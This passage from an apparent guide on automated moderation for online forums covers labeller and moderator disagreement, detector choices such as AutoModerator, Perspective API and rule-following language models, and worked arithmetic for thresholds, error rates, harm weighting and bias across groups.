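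Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers: one on majority labels, one on the share of workers who chose each label, and one that modelled workers individually. All three classified at least 80% of the undisputed posts correctly but only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones, and the model of individual workers did worst on the disputed posts. Measuring accuracy requires one right answer per post, which makes it a strange test for methods meant to preserve several. The third classifier also averaged its simulated workers' answers at the end. However, it was much less confident when it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, and a tool could use that low confidence to decide when to call a moderator.

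A more basic problem is that a simulated jury could be least reliable for the dissenters a forum added seats to include. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for labellers who disagreed more with everyone else. Predictions weren't significantly worse for people who had contributed fewer ratings, so collecting more labels from the same dissenters may not help much.

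Most forums have too little data for a jury model. They can still keep every individual label, record with consent whether each labeller belongs to the group a comment targets, and look at that group's answers separately. If those answers are as clear as the three in the table, the forum can add the comment to its written rule as an example. This means asking people to read abuse about themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues say that these labellers need at least fair pay, clear warnings, a free choice to opt in and mental-health support.

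### Disagreement among moderators

A forum's moderation log can provide free labels from people who know the community, but it needs cleaning first because moderators sometimes disagree. In the Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues examined, 13.5% of moderation actions belonged to disputed cases, in which different moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about the same item.

Moderators disagreed most often when the decision depended on context or on what the author meant. Among cases with a recorded reason, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one community go to another to disrupt it, were also more common among disputed cases. Almost all cases about suicide were disputed. Moderators rarely disagreed about links, formatting or spam.

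Many disputes were just corrections of crude filters. AutoModerator removed one comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren." The study's figures for the bots' share of disputes, 46% in one place and 87% in another, are hard to reconcile. But in disputes where a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, the human had nearly always restored something the bot removed.

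Almost 40% of comments were in the logs because moderators had put the whole thread under review, so the outcome may have had little to do with the comments' content. A forum that reuses its log should leave out such bulk actions and any automatic removals that nobody checked. It should also set disputed cases aside for discussion, because they show where the written rule is unclear.

Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models 24,000 cases to approve or remove, along with each community's description and rules. On a form of F1 where random guessing would score roughly 0.5, the best model overall, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputes between humans. The researchers conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder, and that better models may not be enough.

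The weak result on undisputed cases suggests another explanation, which is that the models were given only the comment, without the thread or the author's history. Moderators can look these up, and even an undisputed decision may be hard to reproduce without them. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may interpret the same text better, but they still couldn't tell whether "mother of the year" was sarcastic without seeing what came before it.

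### Users may draw the line elsewhere

Users may disagree with both moderators and software. In Barnoy's *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (2026), 863 registered users judged ten uncivil comments from AOL's news site that an AI system and paid moderators had already handled. The moderators had approved five, and the AI system had published seven, subject to a human check. On average, users wanted to keep 66% of the comments. Their answers matched the AI system's decisions 65% of the time and the moderators' 54% of the time. When the AI system and the moderators had both blocked a comment as a personal attack, 56% of users would still have kept it.

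In 38% of decisions to keep a comment, users said it wasn't toxic. In another 35%, they agreed it was toxic but didn't think that justified removing it. Labellers asked only "should we remove this?" would give both kinds of comment the same label. The parenting forum should ask labellers separately whether the comment attacks a member and what should happen to it.

Ten comments are far too few to show that users in general are more tolerant than professionals. The users saw the comments without their threads, and they were volunteers in a survey run by OpenWeb, which supplies AOL's comment system. They were also judging as bystanders, and the person a comment attacked might well have answered differently.

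### Whether the rule should ask about intent

The forum's rule doesn't mention the author's intent, but many platform policies do. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) quotes several from May 2024. Twitter's definition of hateful entities covered those that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. Instagram might allow hate speech that someone shared to challenge it, if they made this purpose clear. TikTok's policy covered content that "intends to or does attack" people, so an attack could count without proof of intent.

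Most training data can't support a policy based on intent. Of the 42 datasets that Wang, Koneru and colleagues reviewed, only 20 mentioned intent in the labelling instructions, and 15 gave labellers any context, such as the surrounding conversation. Three did both and also had labellers identify the target of the abuse. The team found a similar gap in 168 papers on detection methods, where only 16 used information about the user, the most common kind of context. The classifier ToxicBERT, for example, flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat.

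More context would help, but it raises privacy concerns, tires labellers and leaves room for different interpretations. A rule can avoid some guesswork by naming things a moderator can check: whether the author addressed the person directly, followed them from another thread, or continued after being asked to stop. Wang, Koneru and colleagues also suggest asking people about their purpose before they post. This gives well-meaning authors a chance to reconsider, but trolls can lie about their purpose.

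A forum that wants to reduce experienced harm could decide whether to remove a comment by its effect on the person it targets, and use intent to choose between a friendly explanation and a ban for the author. Intent is the wrong test for removing most comments. A rule that required it would not cover most of the reported posts in Bejar's testimony, if their authors were telling the truth about not meaning to upset anyone. Disguised hostility, like the questions on AskHistorians, is an exception because the author's purpose is the main problem, so the rule should send suspected cases to a moderator.

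### Signs that a written definition has failed

The clearest warning sign is that moderators keep overriding the same rule for the same reason. Suppose the forum's tool flags 40 comments as personal attacks in a month and moderators restore 18, including 15 jokes between friends. Two moderators can independently apply the rule as written to those 15 jokes. If both find that the rule allows them, the wording is fine and the detector is making mistakes. If both find that it forbids jokes they want to keep, the rule is wrong. If they disagree about what it allows, the rule is too vague.

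Other signs appear outside the override log:

- Members report comments that hurt them, and moderators remove these under a rule that doesn't really fit.
- Trained labellers keep splitting over the same kind of comment.
- The tool answers "ask a moderator" so often that it saves no work.
- New moderators learn the real rule only when a colleague reverses their decisions.

Correcting a rule can also make old labels wrong. In *Case as Judge* (2026), industry experts wrote exemptions to a content policy, including one for educational and risk-prevention material. The exemptions changed the correct risk level for posts whose wording had stayed the same. If the parenting forum decides to allow jokes between friends, it has to find and relabel those jokes in its labelled comments before using the comments to train or test a tool.

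## Choosing a detector and fitting it to the community

Once a forum has a written rule and some labelled comments, it can choose a detector. Some detectors match words and patterns, some score how toxic a text looks to people in general, some imitate the community's past decisions, and some use a language model to apply the written rule. In practice, they differ most in what information they use besides the comment and in what a volunteer can do about their mistakes.

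An in-joke illustrates the differences. On the invented parenting forum, members confess to small failures, such as hiding in the bathroom to finish the biscuits, and regulars reply "Terrible mother. Welcome to the club" to comfort them. The same words would be cruel if a stranger posted them under a question from a woman whose baby was in hospital.

| | Keyword and pattern rules | General toxicity classifier | Model trained on past decisions | Language model given the rules |
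|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Reddit's AutoModerator | Perspective API | A small language model retrained on one community's removals | Reddit's Rules Hub |
| Input | The text, plus simple facts such as account age | The text alone | The comment and whatever else the training examples included | The comment, the rules and whatever else the forum supplies |
| Context it can use | Almost none | None | Local habits; the thread, if the training examples had it | The thread and the speaker's history, if supplied; local habits, if someone writes them down |
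| Cost | Free on Reddit | Free until it closes | Thousands of past decisions and a graphics card | Around a cent a post, or a graphics card |
| How a volunteer changes it | Edits the pattern | Moves the threshold | Relabels examples and retrains | Edits the rule |
| Typical mistake | Flags a harmless comment for one word | Flags friendly swearing and misses polite contempt | Repeats the moderators' old errors | Misses unwritten exceptions |
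| "Terrible mother. Welcome to the club." | Flags the joke and the insult, or neither | Gives both the same score | Depends on what moderators did with the joke before | Flags both until someone adds an exception |

### Keyword and pattern rules

AutoModerator is easy to correct because moderators write the patterns themselves and can see which one a comment matched. The patterns can also use a few facts besides the text. In the Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, some removals happened because an account was new or a comment had drawn ten or more reports.

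None of this helps AutoModerator account for what a comment means. If the parenting forum's list contains "terrible mother," AutoModerator flags the joke every time. A moderator can exempt comments that also contain "welcome to the club," but anyone who notices the exemption can then add that phrase to an insult to avoid being flagged.

The logs contain many errors of this kind. A filter removed one European's comment about body fat because its author had jokingly used "europoor," which was on a list of racist terms. In political communities, a filter for "idiot" removed a comment by someone who said they were scrolling "like an idiot." Moderators restored the first comment but rarely reversed removals of the second kind.

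Patterns do work well where the wording or format is itself the problem, as with much spam.

Many of the mistakes also look avoidable, because when humans overruled a bot, the comment's text usually gave clearer evidence of the right decision than the text in undisputed cases did. A detector that considers the whole sentence should therefore do better, but the best language model in the study scored only 0.59 on the overruled cases, on a measure where guessing would score about 0.5.

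### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a general-purpose toxicity classifier. It defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, points out that the people who labelled its training data could count a comment as toxic if it either was rude or might drive people away. The model therefore learned a broader category than the one Jigsaw advertised. The link between toxicity and leaving is also uncertain, since some experiments suggest that toxic posts keep people on a site longer.

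A score of 0.8 reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, scaled as if half of all comments were toxic. It doesn't mean that the comment is "very toxic" or that 80% of readers would object. If the scaling worked perfectly, a score of 0.8 would multiply the odds that a comment is toxic by four. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds before looking at the text are 1 to 19, so the odds afterwards are 4 to 19, or about 17%. Roughly five out of six comments with that score would be harmless. Real scores don't follow the scaling reliably, so a forum can't be confident in this calculation.

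Perspective also scores each text without information about the thread, the author or the audience, so the joke and the insult in the hospital thread would get identical scores. A volunteer can adjust only the threshold, which would either let both through or stop both. Earlier research that Hartmann and colleagues cite also found that Perspective ignored everything after the first 501 characters, an undocumented limit.

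That design causes predictable errors. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged reclaimed slurs and African-American English, while missing hateful content that takes background knowledge to recognize. Discourse, which makes forum software, warns administrators that its Perspective plugin's default settings would flag a post telling a friend "I f*****g love you man." The plugin's alternative severe-toxicity setting lets that post through.

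Scores also vary by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found the opposite problem in German, which Perspective rates as more toxic than other languages. A bilingual forum that uses one threshold would therefore treat members more strictly in one language than in the other.

### How Perspective became a standard, and what its closure leaves

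Perspective was free, covered 18 languages and returned a single score within a tenth of a second. A small publisher or a graduate student could use that score straight away. Google's name encouraged adoption, as did Jigsaw's work with the Wikimedia Foundation, and *The New York Times* adopted a moderation tool built with Perspective. Once some researchers had used it, others had a reason to do the same, because their results would be comparable. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

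Perspective did better than academic hate-speech detectors in realistic tests, though every tool tested did poorly. Jigsaw also published its own bias tests and much of its documentation, which is partly why critics have found so much to criticize. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has comparable evidence about Perspective's closed competitors.

Jigsaw will shut the service down on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another.

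The closure makes permanent a problem researchers already had with Perspective, which is that Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. When another team rescored a popular set of test prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A forum's flags could have shifted in the same way even if its threshold stayed fixed. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that people can check old studies, but a forum can't use those scores to judge a new comment.

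The easiest replacements have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects the same definition of toxicity. It covers only seven languages, and its makers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone. OpenAI's free moderation service sorts content into 13 fixed categories, and the company can change the underlying model.

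Some forums are moving to general language models instead. On Discourse's support page, someone apparently from the company wrote that its customers now use an AI triage feature that they can adapt to each community. One administrator, whose only toxicity tool was Perspective, had found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate. Someone replied that this model was several versions out of date. These few posts can't establish how well the switch works, but the administrator's trouble is a reason to try a replacement before the old tool stops working.

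### Training on the community's own decisions

A community with a long moderation log can train its own detector. In *SLM-Mod* (2024), Zhan, Goyal and colleagues did this for 15 large Reddit communities. They took 10,000 comments from each community, half of which moderators had removed. They used 80% of the comments to retrain small language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and compared the retrained models with much larger general ones, including GPT-4o. Every model received the comment, the one before it and the community's rules.

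The best small model matched the moderators' decisions 77.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. It also caught 78% of what moderators had removed (its recall), while GPT-4o caught 45%. The general models had better precision, by about eight percentage points between the best of each kind. Giving the general models two or four examples barely helped.

Zhan and colleagues suggest using the cautious general models for automatic removal and the trained ones to fill a queue for moderators. But even the cautious models would make too many mistakes for automatic removal on a realistic mix of comments. Moderators had removed half of the test comments. If only 50 of every 1,000 comments deserved removal, the reported averages imply that the small model would flag 39 of them and 209 others. GPT-4o would flag 22 of them and about 124 others. Roughly 85% of either model's flags would count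 as wrong, although some of those comments would be violations that moderators had missed.

Agreement with moderators also varied widely between communities. The trained models agreed with moderators 91% of the time on r/changemyview, where people debate their opinions, but only 60% on r/AskReddit, where coin-flipping would get 50%. For r/AskReddit, models trained on several other communities did better than its own. A new forum with no log could therefore borrow a model, but it would have to try several, because similarity in size, topic or rules didn't reliably predict which would work.

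### Why past removals teach past mistakes

A model trained on a moderation log learns to repeat what moderators did. But a comment labelled "kept" in the log may be one that no moderator saw. Park and colleagues estimate that one in 23 visible comments broke a widely shared norm, and all of these would enter the training data as examples of acceptable behaviour.

Zhan and colleagues found this problem in r/changemyview, where users award a "delta" to someone who has changed their mind. Their models flagged some comments about deltas that moderators had left up, although the rules forbade misusing deltas and moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data. The researchers concluded that the models were right and the moderators had probably missed these comments, but the test still counted the flags as errors.

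Mistaken removals do more damage. Suppose an old word filter on the parenting forum removed "Terrible mother. Welcome to the club" 50 times and moderators restored it 10 times. The log now contains 40 examples of the joke labeled as a violation. A model trained on the log will probably remove the joke, and a test on comments held back from the same log will count most of those removals as correct. Once the model is running, its removals enter the log and help train the next version.

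Similarly, researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data and then used Perspective to grade the detectors trained on that data, so a detector that had inherited Perspective's biases looked accurate.

Moderation logs also reflect the standards in force when they were recorded. The removals in *SLM-Mod* date from 2016 and 2017, several years before Reddit announced that its content policy would address hate explicitly. A model trained on those removals learns from what moderators tolerated at the time. The best protection is to have people relabel a sample under the current rule without seeing the original decisions.

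### Comments that a community values

A detector that fits its community should also recognise the comments members enjoy, because members will resent losing those most. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. Half of the comments scored in their community's top 5%, and the rest scored in the bottom 70%.

When given simple instructions, general language models rejected over 80% of the comments that communities had rated highly. The researchers examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes by hand. It marked down short, witty or casually profane comments as low-effort or unprofessional, and labelled in-jokes in gaming communities as irrelevant. In communities such as AskHistorians, it also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

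The 80% figure overstates the danger for a flagging tool. The model was asked whether each comment belonged in the top 5%, but half of the test comments did, so even a model that could judge comments very well might have answered no too often. A comment that isn't among a community's favourites may also still be acceptable.

A better comparison uses AUROC, roughly the chance that a detector ranks a highly rated comment above an ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. Given the community's description and the preceding comment, GPT-4o scored 0.62. With the same information, a model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on comments from these communities, scored 0.71. Both gave yes-or-no answers, so the format favored neither. The small model scored 0.65 without any context and 0.66 with just the community's description, so most of its gain from context came from the preceding comment.

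Ranking comments by how non-toxic Detoxify rated them gave a result of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. A forum that tunes its tool to make every comment sound polite may therefore remove some of what its members come for. But upvotes can't replace the forum's definition of harm, because they mostly reflect what the majority likes.

### Giving a language model the rules

A language model that takes written rules doesn't need a log to start. The parenting forum's rule against attacks, taken literally, forbids the joke, but a volunteer can fix this by adding a sentence: "Members may jokingly call each other terrible parents in reply to a light-hearted confession." The exception works only if the software gives the model the confession along with the reply.

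Studies of how well such models work seem to conflict. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run), each small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Given Bluesky's one-sentence definitions of rude, intolerant and threatening posts, the models caught 81% to 97% of violations and passed 91% to 100% of acceptable posts. Four commercial models did about as well.

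Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *PluRule*, got much worse results. They gave models a Reddit comment with its context and asked which of the community's rules it broke, if any. The test covers 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules in 1,989 communities. Even GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, did only slightly better than a trivial baseline, and larger models or more context helped little.

The tests differ in difficulty. Chou and colleagues used standalone English posts, leaving out replies and anything with a link or image, and reported how the models did on posts where the human judges were unanimous. Those choices exclude most of the cases a moderator would hesitate over, including every hostile reply. *PluRule* pairs each violation with an acceptable comment from the same discussion, so a model can't identify the violation just from a heated topic. It also covers local rules, which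 moderators often enforce with unwritten exceptions. In *PluRule*, models did better on common rules, such as those on civility and self-promotion. A forum should therefore expect a language model to apply "no insults" more accurately than a rule that only its regulars understand.

Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 random Bluesky posts, 27 of them unsafe, which is closer to what a community sees on an ordinary day. The open-weight model Gemma 4 had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.42, so it caught about 18 of the unsafe posts and wrongly flagged about 25 others. Google's commercial Gemini 3.5 caught the same number with about 15 wrongful flags. Bluesky's own system had flagged only about three of the 27, with no wrongful flags. A volunteer could check Gemma's 43 flags in one sitting, but if the model removed those posts automatically, most of the removals would be mistakes.

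A safety model isn't necessarily a better choice than a general one. Llama Guard 4, built to screen chatbot prompts and responses, had an F1 score of 0.14 with its own list of harms and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model it was built from scored 0.44. Training on one fixed list of harms seems to have made Llama Guard 4 harder to adapt to other policies.

CoPE, an open 9-billion-parameter model, was designed to avoid this. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on policies that contradicted each other, so that the same comment broke one policy and complied with another. The model therefore had to apply the policy it was given instead of relying on what hate speech usually looks like. CoPE scored 0.91 on hate speech but only 0.73 on harassment, the category closest to the parenting forum's rule. GPT-4o scored 0.30 on harassment because it caught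 just 17% of violations. However, CoPE's developers wrote the policies and assembled most of the tests themselves, and the two models tied on an outside hate-speech dataset.

Results also vary by policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports F1 scores from 0.72 in a game scenario to 1.00 in a language-learning scenario for a model that accepts custom policies. Having the model reason before answering raised the game scenario's score to 0.83 but lowered a film scenario's score from 0.86 to 0.73. A forum therefore can't assume that a setting that helped with other rules will help with its own.

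### Rules combined with past decisions

Several newer systems use both a community's rules and its history. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that return a choice and a probability instead of written text. They gave the models the rules, then added the five most similar past cases with their outcomes. With these examples, one model, Jev, generally became better at identifying which rule a comment broke. The other, Laya, often became more or less likely to flag comments without getting better at telling violations from acceptable comments. A forum that adds examples should check whether the detector has become more accurate, because a change in the number of flags doesn't show that.

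*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and decides the outcome by a vote among the labels of the similar cases. A moderator can change the policy by editing labels in the case library, without retraining the model or writing new instructions. If the parenting forum's moderators knew that the 40 jokes had been wrongly removed, they could find them in the library and relabel them.

A third approach is to train a small model to match comments to rules across many communities. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for It*, used moderation data from Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums, and found that their models also worked on communities and rules absent from the training data. A forum too small to have a useful moderation log could therefore use a model trained on other forums' data and still supply its own rules.

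### Fitting the detector to the forum's means

Reddit's moderators are already finding that one detector can't do everything. Rules Hub is optional, and Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations or removes them. After the announcement, one moderator complained that it could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. That complaint may not be typical, since people who comment on announcements tend to be unhappy. Reddit's own concession is stronger evidence. According to a newsletter from the design company ZURB, Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, though Reddit still aims to replace it.

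A small forum can sensibly start by keeping patterns for spam, links and formatting, and having a language model apply the rule against attacks, with every flag going to a moderator. A large forum with thousands of reliable moderation decisions can also train a small model and compare it with the language model on freshly labelled comments. A general toxicity score is now hard to recommend for a new forum because it uses someone else's definition of harm, which a volunteer can't edit.

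Cost needn't decide which detector a community chooses. Majumdar and colleagues ran the two commercial models with written policies on 4,000 posts, many of which included images. Each run cost $17 to $63, or about 0.4 to 1.6 cents a post. At those rates, a forum with 1,000 comments a day would pay roughly $4 to $16 a day. Gemma 4, which the researchers ran on their own machines, processed 49 posts with text and images a minute, or about 70,000 a day.

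Running an open-weight model also keeps members' posts away from outside companies, which is important for a forum about drugs or self-harm, and the model changes only when the forum changes it. GPT-4o's recall in the *SLM-Mod* tests fell from 56% to 45% between its May and August 2024 releases, and the newer release misclassified 2,166 comments that the older one had classified correctly. A forum that uses a commercial model should choose a fixed version where the provider offers one, and repeat its tests before switching to a newer version.

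The forum should give whichever detector it picks the preceding comment as context, if the software allows this. Otherwise, a moderator should review comments like "Terrible mother. Welcome to the club".

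## Testing the detector and setting the threshold

Published scores are a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a forum's own comments. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took random samples totalling 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet for hate speech. The researchers then compared how public detectors did on these tweets and on the usual tests, using average precision, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall. The mean score was 87.2% on HateCheck (a set of short sentences written to probe known weaknesses), 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

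That drop is partly because only about 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, and any detector's precision falls when harmful posts are rarer. But the detectors also confused hate with ordinary swearing, and political hate was much more common on Twitter than in most academic datasets. These detectors date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones should do better on random posts, but their developers still mostly report scores from the easier kinds of test.

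A detector's results can vary between tests even when harmful content is equally common in each. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial services on datasets in which half of the texts were hateful. The Perspective API wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in one dataset and 42.3% in another.

Recall varies just as much. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, found that Perspective caught 97% of the hateful posts in an older benchmark from the social network Gab, but only 20% of trolling comments that language models wrote for the study. This may be because detectors have already seen old benchmarks in training. However, Perspective also caught less than half of the trolling in two older collections, so the type of harm probably matters more than the age of the test. The 97% figure is of almost no use to a forum whose members suffer mainly from sly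 provocation.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the parenting forum gets 10,000 comments a day, of which 100 are harmful. It is considering two thresholds for the same detector.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Share of harmless comments wrongly flagged | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harmful comments flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful comments missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 495 | about 50 |
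| Precision | 90 ÷ 585 = 15% | 60 ÷ 110 = 55% |

The detector wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless comments, which is 495 comments, and correctly flags 90 harmful ones. Its precision is therefore about 15%. On a benchmark where half the comments were harmful, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 95%.

The high threshold does about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 did on random Bluesky posts.

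Counting flags also exaggerates how much harm there is. The low threshold flags 5.85% of comments when only 1% are harmful. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of Reddit communities about AI, had a milder version of this problem: its detector flagged 3.1% of posts in a general sample where human labellers marked 1.8% as toxic. The study used a standard correction, which a forum can use too:

true share = (share flagged − wrongful-flag rate) ÷ (recall − wrongful-flag rate)

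For the low threshold, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. The correction works only if the forum has measured both error rates on its own comments.

### Measuring the error rates

Labeling a random sample of 1,000 of the forum's comments and comparing the labels with the detector's flags would give only a rough estimate of recall, because only about ten of the comments would be harmful. If the detector caught six of those, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

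A more efficient method is to run the detector on a full day's comments at the low threshold, label all 585 flagged comments, and label a random 1,000 of the rest. Park and colleagues did something similar on Reddit, using classifiers tuned to miss very little and then having people check a sample of the flagged content.

Checking a sample of flagged conversations by hand measures precision well. For *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), an annotator checked 200 conversations that a language model had flagged as toxic and found that seven were flagged by mistake. That is an error rate of 3.5%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 7.1%.

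Recall remains difficult to estimate. The 1,000 unflagged comments would contain about one harmful comment, which implies about nine misses among all the unflagged comments that day and a recall of 90%. But the same result is also consistent with as many as 52 misses, which would lower recall to 63%. The forum can narrow this range by repeating the exercise over several days.

Members or moderators should assign the labels by applying the forum's written rule without seeing the detector's score, and the forum should keep each person's answer in case they disagree. Old moderation decisions can't replace these labels because moderators miss too many violations. Park and colleagues estimate that moderators of Reddit's most popular communities removed only about one in ten violating comments in December 2020.

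The forum needs separate test results for each rule. If 50 of the 100 harmful comments contain slurs and 50 are polite attacks, a detector that catches all of the slurs and ten of the polite attacks has an overall recall of 60%, but a recall of only 20% for the polite attacks. The forum may then need a different threshold for each rule, or another detector for the polite attacks.

It should also choose thresholds using one half of the labelled comments and measure the results on the other half. Otherwise the chosen threshold may work well only on the comments used to choose it.

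### How much worse a miss has to be

Choosing between the two thresholds means deciding how bad a missed comment is compared with a wrongful flag. Call the harm from one missed comment M and the harm from one wrongful flag W. If a flag removes a comment automatically, the daily harm from errors is:

- Low threshold: 10M + 495W
- High threshold: 40M + 49.5W

The low threshold is better when 10M + 495W is less than 40M + 49.5W, which simplifies to 30M > 445.5W, or M > 14.85W. **A missed comment has to do about 15 times as much harm as a wrongful flag before the low threshold is worth using.**

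Lowering the threshold catches 30 more harmful comments and wrongly flags about 446 more harmless ones, or about 15 for each additional harmful comment caught. Only 6% of the comments that score between the two thresholds are harmful. The low threshold's overall precision of 15% makes the change look better than it is, because it includes the 60 harmful comments that the high threshold would have caught anyway.

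People find it hard to put numbers on M and W directly. The forum could instead show members one attack that the high threshold missed, next to 15 harmless comments that only the low threshold flagged, and ask whether they would delete all 15 to remove the attack. Most would probably refuse if the attack were a snide remark, but many might agree if it were a threat.

### When a moderator checks each flag

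A review queue changes the calculation because most wrongful flags no longer lead to a removal. Suppose moderators judge nine out of ten flagged comments correctly, whether harmful or harmless, and reviewing one flag costs 2% as much as wrongly removing a comment. Compared with the high threshold, the low one now leads to:

- 27 more harmful comments removed (30 × 0.9)
- about 45 more harmless comments removed (445.5 × 0.1)
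- about 476 more reviews, which cost as much as 9.5 wrongful removals (475.5 × 0.02)

The low threshold is better if 27M > 54W, so the break-even ratio of M to W falls from about 15 to 2. This ratio depends heavily on how quickly moderators review flagged comments. If the comments stay visible and get half of their views before review, each removal prevents only half the harm and the ratio rises to 4.

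The low threshold also requires a lot more work. At 30 seconds per flag, reviewing 585 flags takes almost five hours a day, compared with about 55 minutes for 110 flags.

Suppose the team can review only 200 flags a day. If it takes them from the low-threshold queue in order of arrival, it will reach about 31 harmful comments, roughly half of what it would reach by clearing the high-threshold queue. If it starts with the highest scores instead, it will reach about 66. A low threshold therefore makes sense for a small team only if the software can sort the queue by score.

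Tonneau and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Twitter. Reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would have caught 20% to 40% of the hate in most of their samples, while catching more than 80% would have required reviewing at least 10% of tweets. At a 10% review rate, even a forum with 10,000 comments a day would have 1,000 to check.

### Weighting misses by harm

So far, every missed comment has counted the same. A better estimate of harm multiplies a comment's views by the share of viewers it hurts and by how severely it hurts them. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that views are arguably more relevant to harm than the number of hateful posts, but had no data on views.

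In this invented example, two detectors each catch 60 of the forum's 100 harmful comments.

| Type of comment | Number a day | Views each | Share of viewers hurt | Severity | Harm each | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snide remark | 80 | 50 | 10% | 1 | 5 | 37 | 28 |
| Attack on someone as a parent | 15 | 100 | 20% | 3 | 60 | 3 | 8 |
| Threat | 5 | 200 | 30% | 10 | 600 | 0 | 4 |

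Each detector misses 40 of the 100 harmful comments, for a recall of 60%. The comments that detector A misses cause 37 × 5 + 3 × 60 = 365 points of harm. Those that detector B misses cause 28 × 5 + 8 × 60 + 4 × 600 = 3,020 points, more than eight times as much. Without a tool, the total would be 4,300 points, so detector B leaves 70% of the harm in place despite catching 60% of the comments.

The forum's software can supply the view counts, and members can say in a short survey which kinds of comment would hurt them. The severity weights are a judgement, so it's worth repeating the comparison with different ones. If a threat gets a severity of 3 instead of 10, detector B's misses still cause almost four times as much harm as detector A's.

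An average over viewers can also hide the harm to the person a comment targets, who may be hurt far more than anyone else. The forum should count that harm separately. It should also include the harm from comments that the tool caught only after people had read them.

The same weights can replace M in the break-even calculation. If the 30 extra comments that the low threshold catches are all snide remarks, they total 150 points. Automatic removal is then worthwhile only if a wrongful flag does less than about a third of a point of harm. If one of the 30 is a threat, the total is 745 points and the limit rises to 1.7 points. The people running a forum therefore need to know how severe the harmful comments between its thresholds are, as well as how many there are.

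### Different errors for different groups

A detector can perform well overall but protect one group much less than others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models from Chinese providers on HateCheck. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences. They then compared the models' results on 421 sentence templates, changing only the group named, such as women, Muslims or immigrants.

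One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition names sex as a protected characteristic, but the gaps for women shrank only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and these changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A forum that lists protected groups in its rule should test its detector on the groups the rule leaves out as well as those it names.

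These sentences were artificial, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in real conversations. A moderator can easily copy the method by taking 50 harmful comments from the forum's own test set, changing only the group each one mentions, and checking whether the flags change.

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects, labelled for sexism by native speakers of each. Its F1 score, averaged over sexist and non-sexist comments, was 0.84 for Moroccan Arabic, 0.78 for Saudi and 0.74 for Egyptian. Because different people labelled each dialect, the gap could reflect differences in what the labellers counted as sexist rather than in how well the model understood the comments.

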